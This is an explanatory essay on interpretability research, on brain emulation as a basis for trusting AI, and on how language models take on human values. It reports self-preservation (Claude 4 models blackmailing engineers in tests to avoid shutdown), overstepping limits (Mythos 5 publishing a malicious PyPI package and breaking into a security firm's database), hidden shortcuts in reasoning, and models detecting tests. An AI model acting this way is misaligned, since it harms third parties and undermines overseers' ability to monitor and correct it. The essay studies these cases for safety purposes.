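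The autoencoders did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found this by other means. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports this view, since simple methods matched autoencoders at finding this kind of problem in data, and autoencoders brought no consistent gain as detectors.

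Such results do not show whether the features are real, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data generated from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real networks may be arranged differently, so the percentage may not be the same for Claude. Still, a plausible label is poor evidence that a feature is real unless researchers also change the feature and see the expected effect, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

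The probe's success shows only that the activations contain information about harmful intent, not how the model produces or uses that information. Developers can therefore monitor a model quite effectively without understanding how it works.

### Training a network to be readable

In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself simpler by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. One of these models had to finish a piece of code with a quotation mark that matched the opening one, single or double. The researchers found a small circuit for the task. One unit signals that a quotation mark is present, and another signals which type it is. Attention then copies the type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The circuit could do the task on its own, and the model failed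 when the researchers removed it.

Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss. But such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of equal ability, so no company could afford to build a competitive product this way. The models may be more useful as simple examples that help researchers recognise similar circuits in ordinary networks.

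### Reading what a model writes

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning in minutes, but it gives only a partial view of the calculation. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it had worked out the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described a calculation they could find no trace of. If they also suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer and made up steps that led to it.

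Training can make the written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

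Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that read activations directly therefore matter more than they did when Anthropic traced the sum.

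### A change of aims

Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular-addition network and later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he thought the most ambitious version of interpretability research was probably dead. He saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking before competition pushed companies to release systems at least as capable as people.

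That December, he and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions would directly make AI safer. One influence he named in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests. Testers can look for that problem without explaining how the whole model works.

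Anthropic's team has also changed direction. Lindsey writes that it used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work, but that it now favours research likely to help with safety within 18 months. The team investigates why models have misbehaved, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and develops ways to catch problems that do not appear in a model's writing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a new tool that explains activations in ordinary words instead of diagrams. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The pair scores well only if the description contains the information needed to rebuild them. Before Anthropic released Claude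 Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested, though its written output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

Lindsey attributes the change to the growing need for practical help and does not present it as an admission that full understanding is impossible. The change is therefore weaker evidence about what science can achieve than Nanda's remarks are. Both teams, however, no longer act as if they can wait for a complete explanation.

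### Steam engines and moving targets

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of the most efficient possible engine in 1824, and others had turned it into modern thermodynamics by the early 1850s. Simon and colleagues base their hopes for a theory of deep learning partly on this history. Carnot's result in its modern form is very short:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

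An engine that takes in heat at 150 °C (423 K) and gives it off at 40 °C (313 K) can turn at most 26 per cent of the heat into work, whatever its design. Calculating this limit does not require following individual molecules. A theory of networks might similarly give reliable limits without an account of every weight.

The comparison with the steam engine suits the theory of training better than it suits interpretability. Newcomen understood his engine's mechanism, since he had chosen where to put each valve, but he lacked a general theory of heat. The builders of a network lack both a general theory and an understanding of how the network works, and a law as general as Carnot's would not explain the mechanism.

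Thermodynamics took more than a century to develop, but steam engines obeyed the same physics throughout, whereas language models change quickly. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it five months later. By November 2026, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2. The tools for studying models change almost as quickly. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues already doubted that the kind of feature they used was the best way to describe a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved another recent tool, which identifies the concepts in a model's middle layers by measuring how small changes there would affect its output. Their version discards measurements that are mostly noise and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

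This turnover matters less if findings about one model also hold for the next, and there is some reason to hope they will. Nearly all language models are still transformers, and the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If larger models rely more on general concepts, they may have fewer separate mechanisms to explain for each ability. AI systems could also do much of the tracing. A reply to the Google DeepMind post objected to judging basic research by its foreseeable uses, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how people would use their theories.

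A successful prediction about a new model would be strong evidence for the optimists. Researchers might work out what determines whether one model obeys a suspicious request, then predict how its successor will respond to a kind of request that nobody has tried. If they did much better than people who had seen only the test results, their explanation would have held for a second model. The optimists' case would also be stronger if the share of prompts researchers could explain rose from a quarter to nearly all, on the models then in use and with less work per prompt.

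The pessimists would be right if that share stayed low with each new generation while the models did more of their reasoning without writing it out, or if circuits found in one model kept failing to appear in the next. If simple probes kept performing best, that would support the pessimists less, because a probe can be the better detector even when a good explanation exists.

One result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues favours the optimists. In an automated test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the new tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. But there was always a fault to find, and the people who set the test knew what it was.

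## Whether a copy of a person can be trusted without being understood

Until researchers can explain a network well enough to predict what it will do, anyone who relies on it needs some other reason to trust it. People face the same problem with one another. A parent who hires a childminder can't inspect his brain, and would learn little if she could. She relies on references, what she has seen of him, and her general knowledge of how people behave.

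The builders of an em could reason similarly. They might understand how it works no better than developers understand how a trained network works, but they would know which person they had copied.

### Values that come with the copy

The porting argument applies to character as well as skill. A good enough copy will do what the original person would have done, whether that is adding two numbers or returning a lost wallet, even if nobody has defined honesty or found the neurons that produce it.

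In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson where the desires of artificial minds would come from. Hanson answered that programmers can write desires explicitly into a program, whereas ems would inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Ems would therefore want mostly what people want, even when a desire no longer served any purpose. In 1994 Hanson also expected human minds to stay much as they are, because people who barely understand the brain can't modify it much.

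This kind of trust depends on how accurate the copy is. A memo posted online in 2026, which assesses emulation as a strategy for AI safety, gives reasons to think that a fluent em could still have a damaged character. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but a common drug or a small genetic difference can alter a person's mood, memory or style of thinking. Slightly wrong learning rules might therefore cause a slow drift that resembles the effect of spending years on a drug nobody chose.

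Yudkowsky doubted that even good copies would stay trustworthy. In a comment on "Emulations Go Foom", a post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he described ems as modified humans with the usual human drawbacks. He imagined a lot of smart people who had seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". He thought that modifying their brains would be difficult without superhuman intelligence, and that they would resent exploitation like anyone else. If ems were smarter, faster and far more numerous than their owners, he thought it historically unrealistic to expect them to tolerate being traded like goods for more than a week.

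Hanson himself suggested in 1994 that a mind might reach its limits after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, and then go mad or stop learning. An em running a thousand times faster than a person would live through 300 years in less than four months. He proposed keeping backups from before the critical age. The blog post *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* predicts that ems would almost certainly go insane, because for every feature of the human environment that their builders reproduced, there might be thousands that nobody had considered. The fact that people adapt to submarines and Antarctic bases is weak evidence either way, because those people still have their bodies.

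On resentment, Hanson replied that he had not assumed ems would be slaves and would prefer free ems who rented or borrowed their bodies. He asked whether Yudkowsky could not imagine great inequality without the poor immediately killing the rich. In his 1994 essay he had compared an upload revolt to short people rising up to kill the tall. Short people don't do this, partly because they have tall friends and partly because they can't be sure which group would be next. He therefore advised letting uploads live and work among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property. Shulman answered that most genocides of the past hundred years had involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. Hanson and Shulman both drew on human history, which is at least relevant to ems, and on either reading an em's good behaviour would depend on its treatment as well as its character.

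*3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, raises a more basic objection. Uploads would not share the aims of humanity, or even of one another, because people don't. Copying makes this worse. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse great power, and we can't tell from references which one. A thousand different people would include about ten abusers, and the other 990 could try to stop them. A thousand copies of one person would include the same number on average, but the copies would all be alike. Probably none would be abusers, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them would be, with nobody left to stop them.

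The original person's record also comes from a life with only ordinary power. A reliable childminder has never had a million copies of himself or the chance to outthink everyone else, so an em could suffer from the same distribution shift that Yudkowsky worried about in AI. But history shows how people of many kinds behave when they gain power, and nobody has comparable evidence about an unfamiliar kind of mind.

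### A copy that nobody can alter

Byrnes thinks it would be safer if people could copy a brain without learning how it works. He imagines an unreadable computer file that perfectly simulates one very smart, kind adult and can't be used for anything else. Changing random parts of the file would mostly break it. People could run many fast copies of this person and give them plenty of time to work out how to build safe AI.

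A reverse-engineered emulation could do the same work, but its owners would also know how to change it. They might train a new version with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace its innate drives with a single drive to raise the company's share price. Byrnes doubts that all the owners would be careful enough to avoid this. Secrets are hard to keep, and once somebody published the results, other people would try all sorts of experiments. He guesses that other AI built on the same principles would follow the first such emulations within a couple of years.

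Byrnes and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about whether understanding makes a system safer because they have different tasks in mind. Yudkowsky is concerned with builders who have to create good values, which they can hardly do reliably without a theory. Byrnes is concerned with people who copy someone who is already good and mainly need to keep her as she is. In that case, understanding how the copy works helps people who want to change it at least as much as people who want to check it.

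The unreadable file would still have to be hard to improve by trial and error, and one commenter on Byrnes's post suspected it would not be. Hanson's own porting argument supports this doubt. A brain stable enough to tolerate small errors in its model would probably also tolerate many small deliberate changes, and a few of those might be improvements. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, also considered larger changes, such as mimicking the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Experimenters could delete the copies that were harmed and keep any that worked better.

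Another commenter suggested having an AI reverse-engineer the brain and scramble the result so that nobody could read it, then deleting the AI. That would produce Byrnes's file, but only for people who already had an AI they could trust with the job.

### How selection changes values

Even if every upload is a perfect, unaltered copy of a person, the values of uploads as a group can stop being typical of humanity. In 1994 Hanson expected the market to copy whichever capable uploads would work for the lowest wages, so that most uploads would soon share the values of a few unusual people. Investors would speed this up by seeking out candidates with extreme and pliable values, because those candidates would be the most likely to repay their loans. He expected selection to favour uploads who saw the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

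Deliberate breeding could take values much further. Consider again the breeders who make random changes to a thousand copies, keep the most productive one and double its productivity in 22 rounds. Suppose each set of changes also shifts some value, such as concern for strangers, by a typical amount σ. If these shifts have nothing to do with productivity, they will partly cancel out. After n rounds, the typical total is:

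σ√n

For 22 rounds, this is about 4.7σ. But perhaps an em that cares less about strangers gets more work done. Let ρ be the strength of this correlation, from 0 to 1, and let i be the number of standard deviations by which the best of a thousand copies exceeds the average, which is about 3.2. The expected loss of concern is then:

n × ρ × i × σ

With a modest correlation of 0.3, the loss is about 21 standard deviations, all in the same direction. The breeders could test for concern as well as productivity, but an em that had learned what the test was for might pass it without having that concern.

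One proposed remedy is to leave a long time between rounds of breeding, so that each improved generation can look for ways to protect its values before the next is made. Another is to stop once the ems are slightly smarter than people and have them design safe AI by other means. Both require everyone with the technology to show restraint. The people running the process might also be poorly suited to it, since breeding would create many psychologically broken copies and anyone horrified by that would refuse to take part.

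Shulman proposed using saved copies to control drift in an em's values. A project would exhaustively test one saved state of an em, including in staged situations, and then start every worker from that state. Each worker would agree to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy after a short time, before new experiences could change its values. Workers could keep what they learned only if the project saved a new state, which would need its own tests. In 2008 Shulman had suggested letting earlier versions of an em judge whether changes had affected its motives.

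He did not think this would necessarily turn out well. A liberal democracy could use the same method to staff its police force, but so could a permanent dictatorship. If a change made ems more productive but more likely to go insane or acquire different values, competition could force everyone to adopt it.

### Emulation as a stepping stone

Shulman also worked with Anna Salamon on whether emulation could make other AI safer. In a talk on their joint work, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argued that a world of ems would not last, because if human researchers can design AI, emulated researchers can do it faster. She thought such a world would probably still be a better starting point than the present, because people could plan ahead for minds that were more or less human.

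Her main argument was that emulation could give the leading project more time for safety. In an arms race, that project may neglect safety to stay ahead. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before any other country. If a project had a similar lead in emulation and could run its ems a thousand times faster than people, the ems would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety. They would also speed up along with their computers, so computers would not seem to them to get any faster. This would give them more time to keep track of each AI experiment before better hardware made the next one more powerful.

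Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. The hardware, scans and neuron models it needs would also help people who want to build brain-like AI, and partial results would be useful to them long before anyone completed a human emulation. In the end, AI advanced by a route that hardly depended on brain scans.

The 2026 memo finds the safety case for emulation weak, largely for this reason. It predicts that AI will be able to do most human work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but that human emulation will likely take longer. Even a superintelligent AI would probably need at least a year to produce the first human emulation, because neurons take months to grow in a dish and a brain takes months to slice and scan.

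The memo also undermines Salamon's figure of 4,000 years. A detailed brain model has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and thousands of processors have to exchange results before each new step. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. At a hundred times human speed, they have one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return. The author concludes that ems could run at up to about five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 years. That would still be valuable, but each em would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, and a project could hire many ordinary researchers for the same money.

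Other objections concern trust. Scanning would kill the volunteer, and the result might be "effectively drunk or insane". Making an em much smarter would be a far larger intervention than the drugs that already change people's personalities. Researchers also wouldn't need an em to study human values, since they can interview living people and study language models. The author sees a role for emulation mainly if governments agree to pause AI development worldwide for long enough to finish developing ems. The author guesses that there is a 10 per cent chance that ems would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance of a pause, which makes 1 per cent overall, but describes the calculation as deliberately simplified.

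The memo also argues that a language model may be more trustworthy than an em, because developers can see more of its internal states and will have put far more effort into training and testing it. Whether that is true depends on how well the training and testing work.

### What a language model takes from people

Language models might inherit human values too, since they learn from human writing. As the essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs his view, Hanson expects future AIs to be more like people than the usual story of AI risk suggests. On this view, fearing them more than future humans is a kind of favouritism towards one's own group.

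In May 2026, Schons was more cautious when he spoke to the Allen Institute, a medical research organisation in Seattle. He said that language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour, but that they lack the brain's architecture, which an emulation would have.

They don't simulate any one person either. Suppose that in nine out of ten stories with a certain opening, an AI character accepts being switched off, and in the tenth it blackmails an engineer. If a model gives the blackmail ending a probability q, its average loss on the choice of ending is:

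−0.9 ln(1 − q) − 0.1 ln q

If one in ten similar stories in the training data ends in blackmail, a perfect predictor would write that ending one time in ten. The model has learned from many authors and characters, some of them villains, and nobody can vouch for them all. Developers then train the model further to behave consistently like one character, such as Claude.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied what happens when that training leaves gaps. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in these tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The researchers concluded that the model had reverted to what it had learned from text, treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI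 in such a story might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, with the assistant behaving well in all of them. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material, or about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

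A different set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In each, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant in the examples never had to act or resist temptation itself, but training on them changed how the model acted in the tests, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

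Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In about 12,000 of the stories, the characters showed good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. The researchers wrote these stories because they thought a model's representation of a character draws heavily on human psychology, so training on healthy habits might also encourage other good behaviour. They are not sure this is why the stories helped, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

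These improvements lasted through later training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when researchers asked what "you" think and what "Claude" thinks, which suggests that the model and the character had not fully merged. Kutasov and colleagues can't fully explain why their methods work, and Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

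### Intrusions into real systems

Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, but some of its later models still broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model had to find a secret on a fictional target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, which it had repeatedly written in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the attacks to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

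In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Researchers later reran the model from several points in the episode with different evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence piece by piece without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

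Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real. That may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it.

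Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, though extra alignment training reduced it. Audits before release had not revealed anything this severe. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the harm was only simulated.

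### How far the comparison with a copied person holds

Language models inherit a detailed knowledge of human values. Three million tokens of advice could hardly have changed Claude's conduct so much if it had had to learn ethics from scratch. But a model can know a norm and still not follow it. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. People do this too, and an em would presumably do it about as often as the person it copied, but nobody has a similar baseline for a language model.

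Similar-looking behaviour may also have different causes in an em and a model. Someone who badly wants to finish a job may explain away any evidence that he should stop, and Mythos 5's reasoning reads much like that. If an em did this, psychologists could use what they know about self-deception, because the em would work as a brain does. Mythos 5 may instead have been imitating human excuses, or later training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences.

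This matters most in situations that people have seldom written about. The models in the cybersecurity tests had worked for 10 to 34 hours on attacks that might have been simulated. An em in that position would be tired and confused, but it would still have the original person's character. A language model learned to match human text, so it is less likely to behave as a person would when there is little text to match.

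Shulman's testing methods carry over much better to language models. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from saved points and changed what the model saw, which is very nearly what Shulman had proposed for ems. Anthropic learned from these tests, which nobody can run on a living person, that the research model's good behaviour might have been an accident. Most conversations with a language model start from the same fixed weights, much as Shulman's workers would start from one saved state.

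Developers change a model's weights by training it further, and they do this many times before it reaches users. This process is closer to breeding ems than to copying a person. Developers select for helpfulness and success at tasks, and any value that interferes with those can weaken, as concern for strangers did in the example. But developers can also train directly for good values, which breeders who looked only at productivity would not do.

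A language model can build up a track record, but that record applies to only one version. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody could have relied on this improvement in advance, and the next version will need testing again. An em would start with the track record of the person it was copied from, and that record would remain some guide to the em's behaviour as long as nobody changed the em.
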